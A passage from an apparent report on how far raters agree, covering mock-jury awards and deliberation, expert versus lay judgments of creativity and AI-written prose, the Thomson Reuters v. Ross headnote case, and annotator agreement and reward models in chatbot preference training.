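Personal scales are much less of a problem if the same people judge every case. Dividing each juror's awards by that juror's average would make the three rows of awards in the table identical. This correction is usually impossible for a real jury, which decides only one case, but a developer can make it if each rater scores many texts. If each rater sees every case, the order of the cases will also be much more stable than the scores.

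A bounded scale can make raters look more alike than they are. Two people who both answer 5 out of 6 may mean quite different things by it, and nobody can answer higher than 6. The agreement on punishment is therefore good evidence that jurors roughly agreed on how the cases rank, but weaker evidence that they wanted equally severe punishments.

Not all the variation in dollar awards was arbitrary. Kahneman and colleagues found that the harm to the plaintiff and the size of the company strongly affected awards. A company's size gives jurors some idea of how large a sum would matter to it, so it may partly serve as a reference point. A suggested figure could also bring jurors' awards closer together, whether or not it was the right amount.

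### What discussion did to awards

Synthetic juries don't discuss the case, and discussion might have brought the extreme awards closer to the middle. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) tested this with more than 500 mock juries and over 3,000 people eligible for jury service, comparing each jury's verdict with the median of its members' judgments before discussion.

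Juries' dollar verdicts were systematically higher than the median award their members privately favoured, a pattern the researchers call a "severity shift". For example, six jurors might privately favour awards of $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $1 million. The median is $150,000, so a verdict of $400,000 would be a severity shift even though two of the jurors wanted more.

Schkade and colleagues attribute the shift towards higher awards to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which people who want a higher award have more persuasive arguments, such as the need to make a rich company take notice, than people who want a lower one. On a rating scale of punishment severity, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Members who already lean one way hear mostly arguments for that side, and their views become more extreme.

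In these experiments, discussion made awards more variable as well as larger. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of *Punitive Damages*, lists both effects among its main findings. Larger awards need not mean more disagreement between juries, since doubling every award would leave their order and ratios unchanged. The greater variability is surprising because groups that merely adopted their members' median should vary less than individuals do. Discussion seems to have undone some of the benefit of having several people decide.

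Mock jurors might be more cautious if a company had to pay their awards. But none of the mock juries' awards had to be paid, so the lack of consequences does not easily explain why verdicts were higher than the jurors' own earlier judgments.

### The same jury on a similar case

A jury can't simply decide the same case twice, because its members would remember the verdict and probably repeat it. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) partly avoided this problem in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* Participants discussed cases online under pseudonyms. Between cases, the researchers changed the names participants saw for one another so a group could meet again without realising it, then compared the group's decisions on similar cases.

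The experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 online trials, according to a summary on the legal website JD Supra. Groups that deliberated made consistent decisions about 63% of the time. "Nominal groups", which the researchers formed by combining the decisions of people who had not talked to each other, were consistent only about 46% of the time. Juries were as consistent as individuals, although Hu and colleagues had expected early remarks to send the same group in different directions on different occasions.

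Discussion therefore prevented the loss of consistency that came from combining votes without it, but did not make groups more consistent than people working alone. Averaging usually makes ratings more reliable, but a majority verdict can easily change when a group is closely divided. Suppose that five people split three to two, and that each independently has a 70% chance of giving the same answer on a similar case. The same side would win the second vote only 58% of the time. If discussion had first persuaded the two dissenters, and all five then had a 70% chance of repeating the shared answer, that side would win 84% of the time.

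Hu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that consistency arises partly because discussion hardens the initial majority's opinion. If so, a group that begins with a slight majority for the wrong answer could become more consistent by becoming more firmly wrong. The masking also hid only the other members' identities. People could still remember the arguments and bring their new opinions to the next case, so the two discussions were not fully independent.

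The 63% is hard to interpret by itself, because two similar cases may differ in a way that justifies different decisions. For comparison, *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that most professional judges made the same decision in 60–80% of comparisons between similar cases of their own. Decisions by different judges on similar cases matched only about half the time, and at most about 60% of the time. The cases and the ways of matching them differ too much to rank judges against online juries, but the results for judges show that people who are consistent in their own decisions may still disagree with each other.

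Different juries are likely to disagree often when a case divides the public. *Jury Research in America*, a review of early studies, reports that the majority on the first ballot eventually wins in about 90% of juries. If so, the verdict in a divisive case depends heavily on who happens to be on the jury. Suppose 60% of the public would initially side with the plaintiff, and courts draw twelve jurors at random. About 75% of juries would start with a majority for the plaintiff, counting half of the ties. If the first majority wins 90% of the time, two juries would reach the same verdict only about 58% of the time, little better than the 52% for two people chosen at random. If 90% of the public leaned the same way, nearly every jury would start with the same majority.

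### When discussion helps

Scholars disagree about whether groups should deliberate. Hans, Diamond and colleagues (2024), in *Judgment by Peers*, explain that deliberation can improve fact-finding because people with different backgrounds exchange views and test one another's interpretations. They conclude that lay judgment has much value. But *Should Juries Deliberate?* (2017) argues that discussion often produces worse judgments than combining people's answers without it. Its alternatives include voting, averaging people's probability estimates, and the Delphi method, in which members typically give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the others' answers and then revise their own.

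Hu and colleagues measured how consistent the decisions were, not whether they were right, so their experiment does not settle this dispute. Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether discussion improves accuracy.

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues put such questions to more than 4,000 people at a public event. As WBGO (2018) reported, participants first estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, discussed half of the questions and agreed on an estimate for each. The averages from groups that had talked were more accurate than those from the same number of people answering independently.

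A person who knows roughly how many storeys the tower would have can improve everyone's estimate. Others can check the reasoning and easily reject an estimate of three kilometres. In a discussion of punitive damages, no such fact can show that $400,000 is better than $150,000. The side with the more forceful arguments can therefore move the whole group, and can move it far because the scale has no upper limit. Discussion is more likely to bring separate groups together when someone can point out a fact that the others will recognise as relevant. When the remaining question is how much is too much, each group is more likely to strengthen its initial view, and two groups that started on different sides may end up further apart.

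Judging whether the lighthouse story copies the novel involves both kinds of question. One rater may notice that the stranger's confession follows the novel scene by scene, and the others can check the book. Discussion would probably improve their answers on that point. They may then argue about whether the shared scenes amount to copying, and a three-to-two split may become unanimous without anyone learning anything. A developer who wants the benefit of discussion should record each rater's answer beforehand, as Schkade and colleagues did, because a unanimous label could come from a group that was nearly evenly divided.

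## Originality and creativity rated by experts and novices

Raters who disagree about which scenes a story shares with a novel can check the book, but they have nothing so simple to check if the developer asks whether the story is original. This is partly because "original" can mean that the author did not copy the work, that the work is statistically unusual, or that it is creative and good.

### Not copied, unusual or good

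In US copyright law, a work is original if its author created it independently and it shows at least a little creativity. The Supreme Court set this threshold in *Feist* (1991), where a telephone company claimed copyright in its white pages. The Court held that the alphabetical list of subscribers fell short, but it expected the vast majority of works to pass easily. A work does not have to be new. If two poets who know nothing of each other write the same poem, the Court explained, both poems are original.

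A work is statistically unusual if few others resemble it. When psychologists ask people to think of uses for a brick, for example, they often give more points for rare answers. The score then depends on the size of the comparison group. An idea that occurs to 1% of people has an 82% chance of being unique among 20 other people, but less than a 1% chance among 500.

Psychologists usually require creative work to be valuable or suited to its purpose as well as new. A story made of random words would be extremely unusual, but it would be no pleasure to read and would not be creative in the everyday sense. A story can also be excellent with a familiar plot, as Shakespeare's borrowed plots show.

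The legal meaning of originality would make a poor label for most purposes, because nearly every story meets it. A developer who wants to know which of a model's stories are most original needs one of the other meanings, and has to tell raters which one to use.

### Case summaries and the "creative spark"

A recent case about AI training data depended partly on how little creativity copyright law requires. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train an AI search engine to find passages that answer a lawyer's question. Its contractor produced about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and Thomson Reuters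 sued.

Court opinions are free for anyone to use, and Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's wording. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Bibas (2025) illustrates this with an invented headnote that cuts a 37-word sentence from *Feist* to 18 words and adds hardly anything, and few people would call it creative.

In 2023 Bibas thought that a headnote's originality depended on how much it overlapped with the opinion, and he left the question to a jury. In his 2025 ruling, he compared the editor to a sculptor who chooses what to cut from a block of marble. On this view, even a headnote that quotes the court word for word is original, because the editor chose which words to keep. The headnotes had not changed between the two rulings, but the judge had adopted a different idea of what the question meant. A developer who saw only the two answers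 might put the difference down to carelessness.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the ruling. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the headnotes "possess a creative spark" and that Ross had not made fair use of them. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court reasoned that someone had to decide which points of law mattered and how to express them. The court did not go as far as the marble analogy. None of the 2,243 headnotes at issue copied a judicial opinion word for word, so the judges left open whether a verbatim headnote would be original.

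Bibas in effect carried out a large labelling task as the only rater. He compared 2,830 memo questions, one by one, with the matching headnotes and opinions, and ruled for Thomson Reuters only where no reasonable jury could disagree. He did so for 2,243 questions (79%), and the others have to go to trial. The legal test for similarity is how an ordinary user of the product would react, and Bibas reasoned that a judge who uses Westlaw is one. Although judges are experts by most standards, Westlaw's intended users are experts too.

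Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, because owning the wording would come close to owning the idea. An editor may have only a few ways to state a legal rule briefly and accurately. Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

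### Rating creativity without a definition

*Feist* gives judges a minimum standard of creativity but no way to compare how creative two poems are. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile described the consensual assessment technique, a method for making such comparisons without first defining creativity.

A researcher has people make the same kind of thing under the same conditions, such as a collage from one set of coloured paper. Judges who know the field then rate how creative each collage is, using their own idea of creativity. They work alone, see the collages in different orders, and rate them relative to one another rather than to the best work in the field. They usually rate technical skill and overall appeal separately, so that the researcher can check whether the creativity ratings only reflect how well made or likeable the collages are. The researcher then measures how closely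 the judges agree and averages their scores.

Amabile argued that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. The choice of observers is crucial on this view, because nothing beyond their agreement determines whether a product is creative. Since the scale is relative, a story that scores 5 in a weak batch might score 2 in a strong one, so a developer can't compare scores across batches unless some stories appear in both.

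Studies that use the technique often report high reliabilities, but these usually describe the average of the whole panel. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a large panel can have a reliable average even if its members hardly agree:

| Correlation between two judges | Reliability of 10 judges' average | Reliability of 106 judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

A panel of 106 people whose ratings correlate at 0.1 would look more reliable than a panel of ten whose ratings correlate at 0.3. A researcher who wants to compare the people themselves has to compare single raters or panels of equal size.

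### Poems and short stories

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer, Cole and Sexton (2008) compared how 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated 205 poems. The non-experts agreed only weakly with one another, and the two groups' ratings correlated at only about 0.2. Kaufman and colleagues concluded that researchers should not simply replace experts with non-experts.

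Random error is unlikely to explain a correlation that low. Suppose the experts correlated with one another at 0.3 and the non-experts at 0.1, as in the table. If both groups had been judging the same quality, their averages would have correlated at about √(0.81 × 0.92), or 0.86. Panels large enough to eliminate random error would have raised a correlation of 0.2 only to about 0.23.

Novices can therefore share a standard that experts don't. Someone who seldom reads poetry may find it fresh to compare tears to rain, while an editor may have seen the comparison hundreds of times. Each novice may also have strong personal tastes, which is why any two of them agree so little. Averaging their ratings removes these personal tastes but keeps the shared liking for comparisons that experts find stale.

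Experts and novices agreed much more closely on short stories, with a correlation of about 0.7 in a 2009 article by Kaufman, Baer and Cole. This may be because most people know far more stories than poems, counting films and television, so novices have more to compare a new story with. Stories are also longer than most poems and may vary more in basic competence, which anyone can notice. Results for one kind of writing can't safely be applied to another, so a developer who tests lay raters on stories learns little about whether they can judge poems.

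### Expert and lay readers of AI prose

Researchers have more recently compared how experts and novices judge writing by language models. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had writers and AI models produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The human writers had trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes at leading US universities. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which developers have all since replaced with much stronger models.

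Readers saw one human passage and one AI passage, unlabelled and in random order. They chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The expert readers were 28 of the MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own passages. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

In the first condition, the models received instructions and a few examples of the author's work. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT for each of 30 authors by training it further on that author's complete works.

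| | Instructions only: experts | Instructions only: lay readers | Fine-tuned: experts | Fine-tuned: lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose AI for style | 29% | 51% | 74% | 80% |
| Agreement on style (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Chose AI for quality | 27% | 57% | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement on quality (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The percentages for the first condition are approximate because they have to be worked out from odds ratios, which can make the preferences sound stronger than they were. For lay readers' judgments of style after fine-tuning, Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 16.65. This is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. Since the second is the inverse of the first, the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. Readers who choose AI 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, which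 gives a ratio of 16. The reported figure therefore means that readers chose the AI passage about four times as often as the human one, not 17 times.

When the AI was given only instructions, experts clearly preferred the human passages, while lay readers had no significant preference on style and thought the AI passages slightly better written. A developer would have reached opposite conclusions about quality depending on which group it hired. After fine-tuning, the gap between the two groups' choices fell from 22 percentage points to 6 on style and from 30 to 12 on quality, and both groups favoured the AI.

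The experts seem to have noticed habits of AI prose that lay readers either missed or did not mind. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose a passage the more likely a detection program rated it to be AI-written. Lay readers showed no such effect. Features of the writing, especially the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the effect among experts. The program flagged 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and only 3% after. After fine-tuning, the part of the effect explained by clichés and similar features was no longer significant.

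That fits the explanation suggested above for poems, since a phrase seems clichéd only to someone who has seen it often. But 16% is a small share, so most of the experts' dislike remains unexplained.

### Preference and agreement

A group's average preference reveals little about how much its members agree. When experts judged quality after fine-tuning, they chose the AI passage 58% of the time, but they largely agreed on which pairs had the better AI passage and which had the better human one. At that rate, their kappa of 0.67 means that two experts gave the same answer on roughly 84% of pairs. Lay readers had a stronger overall preference, choosing the AI passage 70% of the time, but at a kappa of 0.12 two of them would have given the same answer on only about 63% of pairs. Two people who each chose the AI passage at random 70% of the time would have agreed on 58%.

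Chakrabarty and colleagues expected lay readers to agree less because their tastes vary. Varied tastes may well explain disagreement about quality, but they explain disagreement about style less well, since whether a passage sounds like Han Kang depends on her books rather than on what the reader enjoys. Some lay readers may not have known an author's work well enough to judge. Agreement among lay readers rose from 0.10 to 0.26 when the AI passages were much closer to the author's style, so these readers were not simply guessing.

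More lay readers would solve only part of the problem. If kappa is treated as the correlation between two readers, about 50 lay readers would judge quality in the first condition as reliably as 6 experts (a reliability of 0.81 for both panels). The lay panel would then give a good measurement of what lay readers like, but it would still favour different passages from the expert panel.

The experts' high agreement is not conclusive either. They had all trained in similar programmes, where they may have learned the same preferences, and the human passages came from writers with the same training. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose these experts partly because good writers are likely to be good readers, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A preference for writing like their own cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the experts preferred the AI passages too once the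 models had been fine-tuned.

None of the readers rated originality. A passage that imitates Margaret Atwood may be well written and share no sentence with her books, but the better the imitation, the less distinctive the passage is. A developer who used either of these ratings to measure originality could reward the model for sounding like someone else.

### Authorship and effort in AI art

Lay people also have views on who deserves credit for what an AI model makes. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2025), 432 people took part in an online AI art exhibition. Some only made images with an AI model, some only judged other people's images, and some did both. The ten best submissions won money and a place on a public website.

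Participants thought that making art with AI takes creativity and effort, but not necessarily skill. Effort does not make a work original under US law, while Australia and Canada also consider whether the author used more than trivial skill and effort. Participants were more likely to name the model's users and the artists whose work had trained it as authors than the model or the company that developed it. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, has said that writing a prompt is not enough to make someone an author.

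People also favoured their own images, rating them higher for quality, creativity and effort, though not for skill. The bias was especially strong when the ratings decided who won the money. But they did not put themselves first when asked who should hold hypothetical rights to the images. They were even less likely to call themselves authors than the people judging them were to call them authors. Lima and colleagues suggest that they may have realised that authorship brings liability as well as benefits. They may also have known better than their judges how little they had done.

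The result on prize money is the most useful for labelling. An annotator who writes an answer and then rates it against someone else's has a similar conflict of interest, particularly if a bonus depends on the rating. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this by never showing writers their own passages. Hiding names would not have been enough, because people recognise their own work.

In mock trials, people judged AI-made images more harshly, but lay judges do not always rate a work lower because AI was used. In two experiments (235 and 119 participants) presented at the 2025 CogSci conference, people rated artworks that someone had made by modifying an earlier image. The degree of modification had by far the strongest influence on how creative and how transformed the new work seemed. Whether a person or an AI system had made the earlier image hardly mattered. People sometimes rated the new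 work as more creative when less effort had gone into the earlier image.

The difference may be due to the AI's role. In the mock trials, it made the allegedly infringing image, while in these experiments it supplied only the raw material. Labelling a work just "made with AI" does not distinguish between the two, so raters have to guess which role the AI had, and different guesses may lead to different ratings.

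### Experts or the audience

The case for experts is strongest when originality means being unusual, because a rater has to know many plots to recognise a rare one. Hiring more novices does not supply that knowledge. If they all know the same two famous sea stories, their average rating will still be based on those two. Experts also agree with one another more, so a developer needs fewer of them, but this helps only if their shared standard is the one the developer wants.

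Experts are harder to defend as the standard for what is good. If a developer wants bedtime stories that parents and children will enjoy, MFA graduates finding them clichéd is not evidence that the stories have failed. Courts that apply the intended-audience rule likewise judge similarity from the perspective of the work's intended audience. Chakrabarty and colleagues treat their results as evidence about whether AI writing could harm the market for authors' books, one of the factors in a fair use defence. For that purpose, lay readers' preferences matter more than experts', because there are far more lay readers to buy books.

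But the audience may not have a single view. With a kappa of 0.08, one lay reader's preference barely helps predict another's. A majority label for each pair would hide this disagreement and make a 57% preference look like a fact about the prose. It would also reward whatever small preferences lay readers share, so a model trained on such labels could drift towards phrases that please a slight majority at first sight but tire people who read a lot. Someone who reads the model's stories every evening will eventually become one of those people, so even a developer who cares only about the audience has some reason to consult experts.

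If originality means that the work was not copied, records of how it was made are better evidence than either group's impression.

Before choosing between experts and lay raters, a developer can have both rate the same hundred stories. With 6 experts and 50 lay readers who agree as well as those in the first condition did, each group's average ratings would have a reliability of about 0.81, so we wouldn't expect the two averages to correlate much above 0.81 even if the groups used the same standard. If the correlation were 0.7, as it was for short stories, it would be close to that limit, and the cheaper raters would probably be good enough. If it were 0.2, as it was for poems, the groups would be judging different things, and the developer would have to decide which of those things to measure.

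## Agreement among annotators who compare chatbot answers

Developers who train chatbots usually show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, a broader question than whether a story is original. The choice can depend on accuracy, length, tone, or whether the chatbot should have answered at all, and each annotator has to decide how much each one counts. RLHF trains a reward model to predict such choices, so researchers have measured from early on how often two people choose the same answer.

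### Agreement rates from 2020 to 2026

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid labellers compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers judged some of the same pairs. On summaries by one small model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the training data, two labellers who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time.

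OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, extended the method to many kinds of instructions. The labellers who produced its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group whose labels were not used in training agreed about 77% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant reported a lower figure of about 63%, but this measured agreement between the company's researchers and crowd workers.

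For newer datasets, researchers more often report chance-corrected measures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained each annotator's labels for two datasets that had been available only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers, chose one or called a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between the two scores shows which answer they preferred.

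For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate single answers to prompts about gender. The researchers calculated agreement on toxicity separately for women, men, liberals, conservatives, and White and Black participants.

| Data | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
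| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Summaries, 2020 | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training labellers with each other | about 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Held-out labellers with each other | about 77% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowd workers | about 63% |
| MultiPref | Annotators with each other | weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Annotators with each other | weighted kappa 0.39 |
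| Toxicity ratings, 2024–25 | People in the same demographic group | alpha 0.33–0.44 |

If annotators prefer the first and second answers equally often, 73% agreement corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.46, and 63% to 0.26. The weighted kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are not directly comparable with these because they weight disagreements by squared distance. A disagreement between significant preferences for opposite answers counts 16 times as much as one between a tie and a slight preference. The table therefore can't show whether agreement has risen or fallen since 2020. The last row suggests that demographic differences are not the main reason for low agreement, since people within each group also disagreed a great deal.

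### What raises or lowers the figures

Agreement depends heavily on how different the two answers are. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person. Agreement may therefore fall as a model improves and produces fewer obviously bad answers, even if the annotators are as careful as before.

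The agreement rate also depends on how ties are treated. Stiennon and colleagues left out any comparison where either person was indifferent. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs. Both express a preference on 80 of them, and they choose the same answer on 60. On the other 20, at least one annotator calls a tie, and on 5 of those both do. Leaving out the 20 gives 75% agreement, while counting ties as an answer gives 65%. If the developer had not allowed ties, and the annotators had agreed on half of those 20 by chance, agreement would have been 70%.

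Screening can raise agreement by selecting people who already think alike. Stiennon and colleagues kept labellers who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers, and later dismissed the weakest performers. This may be why labellers seemed to agree with researchers more than researchers agreed with one another, although the margins of error overlap. Labels from people screened this way reflect the researchers' idea of a good summary, which is useful if the developer wants to measure that.

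The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, including accuracy, clarity and style, and gave more weight to those higher on the list. They told labellers that there were no fixed rules for trading one quality off against another, and that they would learn how to do so through practice and feedback. A strict rule, such as always choosing the more accurate summary, would probably have raised agreement by settling those trade-offs in advance.

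Discussion greatly increased agreement. Researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other. As with juries, discussion may have helped them notice errors they had missed, or one person may have persuaded the other on a matter of taste.

Where three labellers had judged the same pair, their most common choice agreed with a researcher's 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. A majority of three would have agreed 81% of the time if each labeller had independently had a 72% chance of matching the researcher on every pair. The actual gain may have been smaller because some pairs were close to a toss-up, so extra votes added little, or because the labellers shared preferences that the researchers did not have.

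### Why annotators prefer different answers

Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which annotators disagreed about the better answer, excluding those where no one had more than a slight preference. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

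| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several reasonable interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
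| Both refuse, but in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Differences in length were the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot gave 356 words of advice and another gave 53. Someone who wants help choosing may prefer the first answer, while someone who wants a quick reply may prefer the second. Some disagreements arose because the prompt was unclear. When a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt.

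Zhang and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the annotators. Even when one answer is seven times as long as the other, length may not have decided anyone's choice. When three of the researchers classified 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

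Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. If the prompt is unclear, the developer can specify the task or train the chatbot to ask what the user means. If annotators differ over length, the developer may want to let users choose the length. If one annotator has missed a factual error, the developer can correct the mistake by using the other annotators' labels or checking the facts. The developer cannot tell which of these applies from the label "answer A is better".

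### How reward models treat split pairs

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. The model gives answers A and B the scores a and b, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

When the model scores two answers equally, the predicted probability that an annotator will prefer a given one is 50%. A lead of 1.1 points raises it to about 75%. The model should therefore score two answers about equally if annotators are evenly split. But developers often train on the majority's choice alone, which gives a three-to-one vote the same label as a unanimous one.

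Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models distinguish split pairs from agreed ones. One model learned to predict combined helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. The scores it gave the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better answer, 1.22 when they split, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. On split pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34, so the model scored the answers further apart on the most divisive pairs than on ties.

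Training on every annotator's label made the models less confident in general, but no better at telling which pairs of answers had divided annotators. The researchers measured this by how often a model ranked a randomly chosen pair that had divided annotators as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair they had agreed on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and ordinary reward models were right 40–49% of the time.

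The researchers then trained models to predict a range of reactions to each answer instead of a single score. One version predicts the average reaction and how widely reactions vary, so it can distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that people either love or hate. It reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2 while remaining about as accurate at predicting preferences. Another version, which predicts how many people will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These are improvements, but such models would still misjudge many pairs.

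Because a chatbot can give only one answer, a developer might choose to reward the one that more people like. This is reasonable if 60% of users want a short answer and the rest would merely have liked more detail. It is less satisfactory if the other 40% find the short answer useless, or if one clarifying question would have satisfied everyone. The developer can't treat these situations differently if the reward model scores them alike.

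AI judges, which developers use to evaluate chatbots, had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge chose a winner in 74% of the pairs that annotators disagreed about and 73% of those they agreed about. When annotators disagreed over whether complying with a request was better than refusing it, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer that chose a cautious policy would lose points for it, even though some annotators preferred that policy.

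### Whether annotators agree with themselves

Disagreement between annotators could come from stable differences in taste or from each person answering inconsistently. Suppose two annotators have the same preferences, but each sometimes chooses the answer they like less by accident. They would agree only 73% of the time if each made this mistake on about 16% of pairs, and each would then repeat their own earlier choice only 73% of the time. If annotators repeated their choices 95% of the time, such mistakes could explain only about 5 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement.

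Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such evidence in two datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores were at least 15 points apart. That threshold is close to one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores.

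The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 37%. Across all pairs, the rates were 20% in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673). PRISM's 56% median is surprisingly far from its 20% overall rate. The median may come from a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, for which the paper's appendix gives a similar figure of 55%.

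The researchers divide responses into four types. A non-attitude is a score from someone who has no real opinion. People form a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may change with the wording or the occasion. A measurement artefact comes from inattention or a misunderstanding of the task. A genuine preference reflects the person's own values, although these may not be fully settled. The researchers used these types to classify 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given clearly different scores to the same model's identical answers to the same prompt.

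| Type | Share of the 44 cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 57% | Accurate answer about burying a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 32% | Neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 9% | Reply that merely repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 2% | Reply agreeing with a user's political statement | 63 and 85 |

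Someone might score the answer about Kanye West highly for being balanced and later mark it down for avoiding the question. Both scores are understandable, and averaging them could be useful. Differing scores for the geocache answer have no similar explanation, so Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such scores or give them less weight.

The classification is less certain than the percentages make it look. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they could not think of a plausible preference behind the scores, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk fell into that category. Careless use of the slider would produce the same pattern. All 44 cases were also chosen for being inconsistent, so 57% is not an estimate of the share of non-attitudes among annotations in general.

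### Whether similar prompts deserve similar scores

A strong objection in the case of PRISM is that a person can reasonably give different scores to similar items. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the rest, the annotator may have thought that one answer was better, which is what the scores were supposed to record. Even an identical answer can deserve different scores in different conversations, since an offer to change the subject may be tactful in one and evasive in another. The widely different scores that one annotator gave to the same answer to "Hello" are much harder to justify.

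The PluriHarms result depends on only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs equivalent and thought that one prompt was more harmful in each of the other four. In one of those four, one prompt asked how to gain the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asked the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. In about 106 cases, annotators agreed with the researchers about which prompt was more harmful and scored it more than 15 points higher. These cases are among the 240 inconsistencies under the 15-point test, even though they are correct according to the paper's appendix.

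The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. About 29% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

| Equivalent prompts about | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
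| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

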